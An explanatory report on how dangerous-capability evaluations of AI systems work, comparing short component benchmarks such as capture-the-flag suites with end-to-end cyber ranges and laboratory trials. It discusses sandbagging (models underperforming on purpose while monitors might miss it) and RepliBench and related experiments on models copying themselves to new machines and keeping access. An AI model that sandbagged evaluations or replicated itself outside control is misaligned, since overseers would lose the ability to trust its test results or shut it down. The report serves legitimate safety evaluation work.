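# End-to-end threat tasks and component benchmarks for evaluating assembled AI systems

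## Single models, isolated tasks and assembled systems

Before a powerful AI model is released, developers and government institutes test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a dangerous virus. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, take two main forms. Evaluators can give a model many short, separate problems and count how many it solves, or they can have a whole system (the model, the software around it and sometimes a human user) attempt a long, realistic task in a safe setting. The two methods sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same model, which matters because developers and regulators now base decisions about release and safeguards on the results.

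### Models, scaffolds and systems

Some of the confusion in this area arises because people often use "model" for both a product and the trained network inside it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions, and often found the boundary between model and system unclear. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes a similar distinction: models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only with additions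 such as a user interface, so even a plain chatbot is a system.

An assembled system consists of one or more models joined with tools, memory, routing (software that decides which model handles which request) or other software so that they work as a whole. The most familiar kind is the agent, in which a model repeatedly reads the state of the task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, and receives the result. The software that runs this loop is the scaffold, which some developers call a harness. It passes inputs to the model, runs the tools the model requests and keeps track of the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

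The system people use can therefore differ from the model an evaluator scored. Suppose an institute tests a model in January, and by June a company has built it into an agent with web access and a better scaffold. The parameters are the same, but the January score may no longer describe what the product can do. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Its survey of members' practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, acknowledges that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones.

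A model's score also depends on how much effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance, for instance by rewording prompts, adjusting settings or improving the scaffold. Too little effort produces a score that a determined user can beat. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use and misuse. Scores can also be too high. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government evaluators from ten member jurisdictions warn against tuning prompts on the same questions that make up the final score, because the score is then a poor guide to performance on new questions.

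A related quantity is the token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are fragments of text about the size of a short word. The budget roughly measures the computation allowed. A model that fails a task with ten million tokens might finish it with a hundred million, so a score is hard to interpret without its budget.

The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one has compressed it to save money. Safeguards can also differ, so the public version of a model may refuse requests that a special test version answers. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its refusals, train it further and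 put it in any scaffold, and the developer has no control over the resulting systems.

### Isolated tasks and whole scenarios

A component benchmark is a set of isolated tasks or questions, each testing one skill, on which evaluators score a single model. Each item is independent of the others, so a mistake on one does not affect the next. The word "benchmark" alone can have a broader meaning. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) uses "end-to-end benchmarks" for coding agents, and some evaluators call any single test a benchmark.

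In cyber security the usual example is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, which comes from competitions between human hackers. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, in which the player looks for a hidden piece of text, the "flag", and submits it to score. The puzzles fall into categories such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). A computer can mark the tasks because the right string proves success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of these tasks, ranging from non-expert to expert level. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that even the hardest of them "only test specific skills in isolation".

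In biology, models are tested with question sets rather than puzzles. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a language model's results on the Virology Capabilities Test. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material. A harmless question of this general type might describe cells in a dish that have stopped growing and ask for the most likely cause. The full test has 279 questions, but the Beam results cover only the 107 that don't need an image, so they are not comparable with scores on the full test, even though both are reported under the same name.

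Tests of this kind are popular because they are quick. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every objective. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best models once those models all score near the top, which evaluators call saturation.

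An end-to-end threat task tests whether a system can carry out a substantial part of a realistic harmful scenario, in simulation or with harmless stand-ins. The steps depend on one another, so a system that gets stuck early may never reach the later ones.

The cyber version takes place in a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a system can safely attempt a whole attack. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, and the system earns credit for each one it reaches, so a failed attack still yields a score. The model ran inside a standard agent scaffold with a collection of security tools and a budget of up to 100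 million tokens. The score measures the combined performance of the model, scaffold, tools and budget, so the same model might have got less far, or further, with a different scaffold or half the budget.

Ranges resemble real networks to varying degrees. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that a range should have features that public CTF tasks mostly lack, such as a variety of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. The ranges AISI used to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 still had no active defenders.

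For biology, the clearest example of a whole workflow is the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received objectives but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to use AI models as well. The difference in success between the two groups is the uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with ordinary resources.

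The assembled system in the cyber range is a model with a scaffold and tools. The system in the laboratory is closer to a novice using a model and a search engine, who may misread good advice or fail to ask for it. A model's score on virology questions does not measure either of these problems.

The choice of task is also separate from the choice of which system to test. Evaluators can give a single CTF puzzle to an elaborate agent, or test a model with only a basic scaffold in a cyber range. When an end-to-end result differs from a benchmark score, the cause may therefore be the longer task, the more elaborate system or both.

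Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators repeat each task several times. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial. A grader is the procedure that scores a trial. For agents, Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a trial, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the booking counts only if it exists in the airline's database. This distinction rarely matters for a quiz question but often does for a long task, where a system can take many sensible steps and still not reach the goal.

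### Three kinds of assessment

A test result means little for safety without a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route, and what stands in the way. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a decision maker who wants to know whether an AI system would let software developers without security training attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These developers can already program and know the network from inside, so help with either would change little. They lack the ability to get from one machine to others on the network while still running malicious code. This step is the bottleneck, because the harm cannot happen without it and most actors cannot manage it. Even a well-designed test of general programming would therefore measure the wrong ability.

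The Frontier Model Forum sorts current practice into three kinds of assessment. They differ mainly in how much an evaluator must assume to draw a conclusion about risk from a test result.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with older ones. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one that its developer already considers safe without safeguards, the developer can conclude that it is acceptable too. A similar argument applies if the new model is about as capable as one that is safe because of its safeguards, provided that the new model gets similar ones. The tests take days, but the conclusion depends on the earlier judgment being correct. The Forum also accepts that the reasoning becomes less reliable near a dangerous level of capability, where a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to meaningful progress.

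In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test for the abilities that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. If experts think that novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, evaluators check whether the model can get novices through laboratory procedures. A poor result can show that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. But the experts may have picked the wrong obstacle. A model that is bad at devising new biological threats could still help with known ones, and a test of ideas alone would miss that. The Forum also notes that evaluators usually test one model at a time. An attacker could combine a model that is strong on ideas and weak on implementation with one that has the opposite strengths, and get past obstacles that neither could overcome alone.

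In a threat simulation assessment, people or AI systems carry out substantial segments of the harmful scenario from end to end. It can establish that risk is low without assuming which steps are bottlenecks, because evaluators see directly whether the model makes the scenario achievable. If the model does well, the test also helps evaluators estimate the size of the risk and judge whether the planned safeguards would be enough. The Forum calls this the most direct measure of risk widely available, but adds that there is no agreed method for converting a simulated success into a probability of real harm.

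Relative assessments rely mostly on component benchmarks, and threat simulations are end-to-end threat tasks. Bottleneck assessments can use benchmarks, experts who probe the model by hand, or controlled trials with human participants. The Forum broadly suggests moving from the cheaper kinds of assessment to the more realistic ones, but it sees no precise line between bottleneck assessment and threat simulation. The trial by Hong and colleagues could be classified as either. Their results for cell culture alone seem to test one possible bottleneck, while their main measure, completion of three core tasks in the sequence, seems to simulate part of a scenario.

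### Thresholds and the open questions

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer or regulator sets in advance and that triggers safeguards once a model reaches it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model needs stronger protection against theft and misuse before release if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Safeguards can also apply when a developer only suspects that a model has reached a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model called Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold, and that it had paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

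It isn't always clear whether such a threshold applies to a model or to a system. The *Preparedness Framework* introduces thresholds as things that "an AI system" might do, but most of them refer to "the model", and part of the highest cyber threshold refers to "a tool-augmented model". The Astra announcement gives that same criterion for a model, without mentioning tools. If the threshold applies to the model, its developer has to anticipate before release what others might build with it. A threshold for the system allows the model to remain below it until someone else adds a scaffold and the combination exceeds it, perhaps months after the last test.

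Courts have also faced this problem. Sun and colleagues recount how a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene output. The court faulted the system rather than the underlying model because components of the system had elicited the behaviour. The European Commission considers that agents will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as systems, so that the AI Act's rules for both apply. This settles who has duties, but not which tests would show that a given combination is dangerous.

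Anyone who relies on test results needs to know when component scores predict what the whole system can do and when they don't. Some evaluators put most weight on component benchmarks because they are cheap to run, are repeatable, and show which skill has changed. Others hold that only an attempt at the whole scenario can show whether a system can carry it out. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* sets out a third approach, which ties both kinds of test to a threat model and measures how much closer AI brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm.

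## The case for component benchmarks

The main argument for component benchmarks is that a plan fails if any step it depends on fails. If attackers are stuck because they can't find a flaw in a company's software, a model that can't find one either won't get them past that step, however well it writes code or convincing emails. An evaluator can test whether a model finds such flaws with a set of short puzzles, without building a simulated company.

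### The necessary-step argument

Work on safety cases formalizes this reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation use them. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes one kind, the inability argument, which should hold even if the developer published the model with every restriction removed. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how users or the AI system could cause unacceptable harm, then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans. If the system still fails after being trained on such tasks, the developer concludes that it is too weak to be dangerous.

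Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through a version for cyber attacks. In their example, a technical non-expert might use a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They propose two sets of CTF tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The pass mark for each is the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker up. If a non-expert with the model stays below that mark, the model has not raised them to the more dangerous tier. Developers can concentrate on the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The template covers only familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, whose steps nobody can list in advance, Goemans and colleagues rely instead on monitoring after release.

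OpenAI has used similar reasoning in real decisions. A model reaches its High threshold for cyber capability by removing existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reviews severe past incidents and finds that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched a benchmark to each skill and judged that its new coding model was still below High. One of the three benchmarks was a cyber range, so a test of a necessary step need not be a short puzzle. However, the incidents show only what human attackers have needed so far.

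Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) applied a rule-out argument to gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was about to release. They trained it to be as capable as possible at biological threat tasks, with web browsing, and at CTF tasks. It still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model already judged to be below High in both areas. The assessment was partly relative, because its conclusion depends on the earlier judgment about o3. But a rule-out argument requires that a model fail even after someone has tried hard to make it succeed, and the researchers made that attempt.

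### Where the premises can fail

The step has to be one the attacker can't avoid. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* notes that an attacker can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of skills, and that a system is dangerous if it has any complete combination. A low score on one skill is therefore reassuring only if every combination includes that skill. Otherwise the evaluator has to find at least one failure in each combination, including combinations nobody has thought of yet. *Safety Cases* makes it an explicit premise that the red team must be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI systems themselves.

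Someone else may also supply the step. Gekker and colleagues list a scenario in which a talented developer uses language models to write ransomware and then sells it to several criminals. Neither the buyers nor their model needs the skill that the benchmark measures. An attacker could also hire a specialist, or use a second model for the part that the first does badly. Using a second model is getting easier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The evaluator needs to know whether anyone or anything within the attacker's reach can do the step, and a test of one model covers only part of that.

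Even if the step is unavoidable, the benchmark may not measure it. Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, and they suggest that outsiders review the choice. Setting the pass mark is also difficult. To say that a score is below apprentice level, evaluators need to know how apprentices and non-experts perform on the same tasks, and study volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers.

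A low score can also come from weak elicitation. Goemans and colleagues say that elicitation effort should match the attacker. A few prompts may be enough when the concern is a novice, but a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluator doesn't have. They recommend setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose. It also found that models can underperform when told to, and it accepts that its monitors could miss a model that did so without revealing it.

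Finally, the inability has to last. A company can withdraw a hosted model if new tools make it more capable than expected. Goemans and colleagues argue that the safety case for an open-weight model needs more foresight, because nobody can recall the model.

### Practical advantages

Component benchmarks usually contain many tasks, which makes their averages more precise. AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of a model's per-task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation is 0.4, which is plausible when a model solves some tasks every time and others never, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 70 tasks and 20 points with four. AISI has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks, so it treats comparisons based on the ranges as weaker evidence. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and a small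 standard error doesn't mean that the tasks are the right ones.

The savings from component benchmarks must come mainly from people's time, because running the model on them can cost more than running it on an end-to-end task. AISI's July 2026 comparison put one 100-million-token run through a range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, and a single short task at about $15. If all the short tasks cost that much, one attempt at each of 70 would cost about as much as twelve runs through the range. But experts have to build each range, and a laboratory trial needs participants for weeks, whereas a finished set of puzzles can be run and marked automatically. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a bottleneck assessment of a model near a worrying level of capability takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.

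Because the tests are quick, developers can repeat them while a model is still in training. The Forum calls these early measurements leading indicators, and they include benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity on scientific writing before the model can answer questions properly. A sudden improvement might lead a developer to tighten security for the rest of the training run. An unexpectedly poor result is also worth investigating, since the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming. The Forum adds that nobody can yet reliably predict how a given benchmark gain will translate into real-world ability.

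OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High. The scores gave the company some time to prepare, though they didn't prove that the next model would be dangerous.

Component benchmarks also make failures easier to explain. When the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated corporate network, the institute couldn't tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. A failed cryptography puzzle has fewer possible explanations. AISI also noticed that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the institute got past the refusals by retrying. In a long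 attack, a refusal at one step could easily have looked like a lack of ability.

### AISI's narrow cyber suite

AISI's set of short cyber tasks, which it calls its narrow suite, is the best-documented example of the approach. The tasks cover finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering, attacks on websites and cryptography. The full suite has 96 tasks, but AISI uses a fixed subset of 70 to compare new models with old ones. It sorts the tasks by how much experience a human would need to complete them.

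| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The difficulty levels make slow progress visible. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and by the end of 2025 they completed about half. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to solve any expert task. The expert average matters most for the strongest models, but it is the least certain because that level has the fewest tasks.

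AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses time as a finer scale. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take them. It then compares a model's success rates with these times to find the model's time horizon, the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that they resemble the tasks in the suite. The model itself may take more or less time.

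AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold to keep results comparable over the years. It says the limit understates what models can do, which is a problem for the necessary-step argument because that argument depends on the model's best performance. A low score under the limit is useful for drawing a trend but is weak evidence of inability. An evaluator who wants both a trend and strong evidence of inability has to run the tasks twice. In its study of open-weight models, AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed one.

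AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable model at each date. If the horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). In November 2025 the institute estimated d at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9.

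The estimate depends on only a few models, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each one in turn. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software results published by METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon method. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. That study used a 50% success rate and a limit of two million tokens, so its horizons aren't directly comparable with AISI's, but the doubling times are similar.

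AISI acknowledges that the doubling time has limits. Human time is only a rough measure of difficulty, because people and models find different things hard. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. The curve describes past results and doesn't predict when a model will reach a particular capability threshold, or how the same skills would fare against a real network with people defending it.

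The suite is also too easy for the newest models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Both models did much better than the earlier trend suggested, but AISI can't say by how much because its longest task takes only 12 hours. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. METR has a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is near the most that METR's existing tasks can measure.

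### RepliBench

Some threats, such as autonomous replication, are hard to test as a whole, and a component benchmark may be the only practical starting point for them. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps running without human help. AISI's RepliBench (2025) breaks this threat into 20 evaluations of separate abilities, grouped under four headings: obtaining a model's weights (its parameters), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto that computing power, and maintaining access to it. The abilities include passing the identity checks that financial services require.

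AISI's trends report gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble with copying themselves and maintaining access. AISI used the necessary-step argument again, concluding from the weakness at later stages that real-world replication was still unlikely to succeed. It also warned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

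Later experiments by Anthropic support that warning. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests of whether models could spread among poorly secured household devices. Small models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, could complete the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the sequence, with some of the security steps removed. Anthropic expected small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

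The experiments also show how an attacker can avoid a step. RepliBench includes tasks on buying computing power from a cloud provider, but a system that spreads through insecure devices doesn't have to buy any. A model that failed every identity check in the benchmark could still use this route, so evaluators who treated those checks as a bottleneck would be wrongly reassured.

### From scores to capability levels

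A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it has reached a capability threshold, which can't be determined from an average score. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, has published a simple method for turning scores into capability levels. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times and calculate the success rate at each difficulty. The success rate is usually near 100% on the easiest tasks and falls to near zero on the hardest. Evaluators choose a cut-off in advance, for instance 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that cut-off.

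A model might succeed on 95% of tasks at level 1, 60% at level 2, 15% at level 3 and 2% at level 4. Its capability would be at level 3 with a 10% cut-off, but at level 1 with AISI's 80% standard. The lower cut-off makes more sense for ruling out danger, at least where an attacker can try again after a failure, because someone with ten chances doesn't need a reliable tool. The higher one is better for judging how much work a system can do unsupervised. Irregular accepts that reducing these success rates to one number loses information, but argues that people making decisions often need one.

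The capability level can't be used to judge risk until someone compares it with a threat model. Irregular does this with the combinations of skills described earlier, each of which sets a minimum level for every skill it includes. Its example is an AI system that attacks large corporate networks on its own. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to this threat, but if it also has a basic ability to exploit flaws and move between machines, the risk changes dramatically. Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs, as Irregular was then called, add that everyone should agree on the thresholds while the tests are being designed. Otherwise, people will start arguing about a threshold once a model appears to have crossed it, when there is more pressure to move it.

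### Ruling danger out

Critics object that a system can pass a test of every component and still fail at the whole task. OpenAI concedes much of this about its own capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which it says cover only scripted routes and isolated skills, and so miss the abilities that turn a single exploit into a large and lasting campaign.

The case for component benchmarks rests on failures, because a system that fails a necessary step can't complete the whole attack. It doesn't require that a system that passes every step can complete it. If the separate steps are easier than the complete attack, benchmarks will make some harmless systems look worrying, which is a safer mistake than making dangerous systems look harmless. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which fits this view, a developer whose model gets past every bottleneck that experts can identify may add safeguards as a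 precaution or go on to a threat simulation.

This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't cover thresholds that evaluators set one skill at a time. Goemans and colleagues warn that skills can interact, so separate scores don't capture everything a system can do. A model could be slightly below the threshold on each of three skills and still be dangerous because it has all three. Irregular's combinations help only if someone has thought of the right combination and set its minimum levels low enough.

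The reply also limits the argument to models that still fail something important, and in cyber security fewer of the leading models do. In December 2025 OpenAI judged its coding model to be below High cyber capability. In March 2026 it released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In August it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the next level up. Developers can still use the argument for weaker models such as gpt-oss, but for the strongest models they would need harder tasks that those models fail.

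## The case for end-to-end threat tasks

Harder capture-the-flag puzzles would still leave out much of what an attacker has to do. Anyone who starts one knows that the target has a flaw and that the flaw leads to the flag. An attacker who has just got into a company's network has no such guarantees. Most of the machines may be secure, the valuable data could be on any of them, and a password found in the first hour may not matter until the second day. Advocates of end-to-end threat tasks argue that coping with these conditions is a separate ability, and that only a test of the whole attack can measure it.

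### The argument from integration

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft about the company's private set of multi-stage attack scenarios, argues that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between branches or fix errors that their own actions caused. Irregular calls the missing ability orchestration. For example, a system moving through a network has to avoid alerting the defenders while it keeps track of which passwords work on which machines and decides, based on what it has already found, whether to explore one machine further or move on to the next.

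Evaluators could test some of these abilities with short tasks, such as finding a hidden page on a website. But other abilities depend on what the system did earlier. An isolated task starts from a clean state that the evaluator prepared, whereas the ninth step of an attack starts from whatever the system left behind after the eighth, such as a crashed program or a wrong belief about where the database is. To test whether a system can recover from its own mistakes, evaluators have to let it make some. They could save the state from a long run and start a short task from there, but they would have to do the long run first.

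Memory is a similar problem. A long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once. To handle this, software condensed the record of earlier work during runs on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. If a detail is lost in condensing, the system may not have it when it is needed. A short question to the model alone would not reveal this, because it is a property of the assembled system.

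*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of integration. The AI systems tested broke into a simulated company's internal wiki. To get further, they needed to search the wiki for passwords that would open another server, but they didn't search it systematically and never found the rest of the route. A language model can presumably search a wiki when told to, but these systems failed to see that they should.

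Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on both kinds of test. On short tasks simulating network attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On short tasks about evading defences, they scored 52% and 51%. But on the multi-stage scenarios, they scored 59% and 27%. The short-task results alone would have made the models seem much closer than they were. Saturation explains part of this, because Sol's 94% on network attacks left Astra little room to score higher. On Irregular's harder set of 226 tasks, which use real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, so difficult tasks can separate the two models without a simulated campaign.

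End-to-end tests can distinguish between two models that both pass every short task when only one can integrate the steps to carry out an attack. This is a better reason to use them than the one Irregular gives, which is that single-task tests underestimate risk because they miss failures of integration. Irregular's conclusion doesn't follow, because missing these failures makes benchmarks overstate risk, as defenders of component benchmarks point out.

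### Why a simulation needs no list of bottlenecks

In a threat simulation, evaluators set a goal and the system chooses how to reach it. If it gets around a step that experts thought unavoidable, the evaluators will see that in the result even if they didn't predict it. The same is true of human participants, such as the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

A simulation can also provide evidence that a model is low-risk even if it passes every bottleneck test. The Frontier Model Forum counts it as evidence of low risk when a model does well on narrow tasks but is ineffective in a realistic setting. The Forum also says simulation results can help evaluators set pass marks for cheaper tests by showing which scores on those tests correspond to success in realistic conditions.

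Some capability thresholds also describe a whole operation. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical cyber threshold in two ways. One is to develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, which evaluators could test one system at a time. The other is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". A task that gives the model a starting point and the type of flaw doesn't test the second.

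Simulations still depend on assumptions, but about the environment rather than the skills. A system can only take routes that the builders made possible. Ghanem said in February 2025 that AISI's ranges did not test whether a system could exploit the network's human users. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them, so a model that is good at deception could get further there than in AISI's ranges.

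End-to-end tasks also vary in how much of an attack they cover. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has got into the network, because Ghanem and colleagues think there are many ways in and are more interested in what happens next. Liu and colleagues test breaking into websites and spreading through internal networks as separate tasks. The simulations are also short. A complete operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, compared with AISI's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones.

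### AISI's move from puzzles to ranges

AISI began with short tasks for practical reasons. In 2023, Ghanem said, many evaluations consisted of questions and graded answers. The institute often had little time with a model before its release, so it went almost straight to CTF tasks, which a computer can grade. It commissioned some and adapted others from public competitions. The public tasks had a human baseline because hundreds of people might have attempted them, but players had also posted solutions online, where a model could have learned them.

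The tasks were poor imitations of the networks AISI was worried about. Nearly all used Linux servers, while corporate networks also run Windows. They had at most a handful of simulated machines, usually all visible to one another, so a system could quickly map the whole target. There were few false leads and little monitoring by defenders. Ghanem pointed out that much of a real attack is so boring that nobody would put it in a competition for human players. He thought the important bottlenecks were probably in this tedious exploration. If he is right, a benchmark made from competition puzzles leaves out the most informative part of an attack.

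Ghanem accepted that AISI could have fixed each of these faults within the CTF format, for instance by adding decoy machines or a monitor. AISI decided to build ranges from scratch instead because the existing ranges did not suit its purpose. Companies had designed some for older kinds of AI and many others for training people, often with few possible actions, which pointed the player towards one weakness. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were rare partly because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

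AISI runs its ranges on its own physical servers, each hosting many virtual machines (complete simulated computers). This lets the institute add what the puzzles lacked, including firewalls between parts of the network. Designers can generate ranges automatically by combining weaknesses from a stock list, but Ghanem thought this made it hard to build a coherent network. In a real company, a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network works. A range can test whether a system carries information between steps only if its designers have put related information in different places.

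### How a range is built and checked

AgentCyberRange, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues at Fudan University, is open for other researchers to use, so its design is easier to examine than AISI's. It has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, of which 43 are part of an attack route and 113 are decoys. The networks have several layers, so a system can't reach every machine from its starting point. Some machines restart from time to time, which tests whether the system can keep its access. Some run antivirus software, and in a few networks another AI agent defends the network and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

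The researchers vary how much they tell the system. At the lowest level, it gets only the address of the entry point. The next level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds specific weaknesses and hints. Running the same system on the same network at different levels lets evaluators measure how much the information supplied in an isolated task helps. In the separate website tasks, telling systems which pages were vulnerable raised success rates by up to 22 percentage points.

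The researchers' software checks the outcome of each run. In the network tasks, it looks for a marker file on each machine the system has taken over. Where the task requires an administrator's control, the marker has to be in a folder only an administrator can use. The system gets credit whatever route it takes. The website tasks are stricter, since an exploit counts only if it matches a flaw on the researchers' list. The systems also found real flaws not on the list, including previously unknown ones in popular software. The stricter check makes scores comparable, but it removes some of the freedom to choose a route, which is supposed to be the advantage of an end-to-end test.

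Every run also needs a limit. Liu and colleagues allow 500 steps and two hours for each network task. The model GLM-5.1 used an average of 111 of the 120 minutes, so the time limit may have ended many of its runs while it could still have made progress. AISI limits tokens instead, which doesn't penalise slow models. But AISI found that recent models would probably have kept improving even beyond 100 million tokens.

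### Average progress and finished runs

Evaluators can give partial credit for the steps or milestones a system completes, or count only the runs that reach the final objective. AISI reported both figures for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April 2026. The model completed an average of 22 out of 32 steps and finished 3 runs out of 10. Both figures are needed to work out how far the unfinished runs got. The three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 steps completed across all ten, so the other seven averaged about 18 each. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6's runs, and most of its lead came from the three runs it finished.

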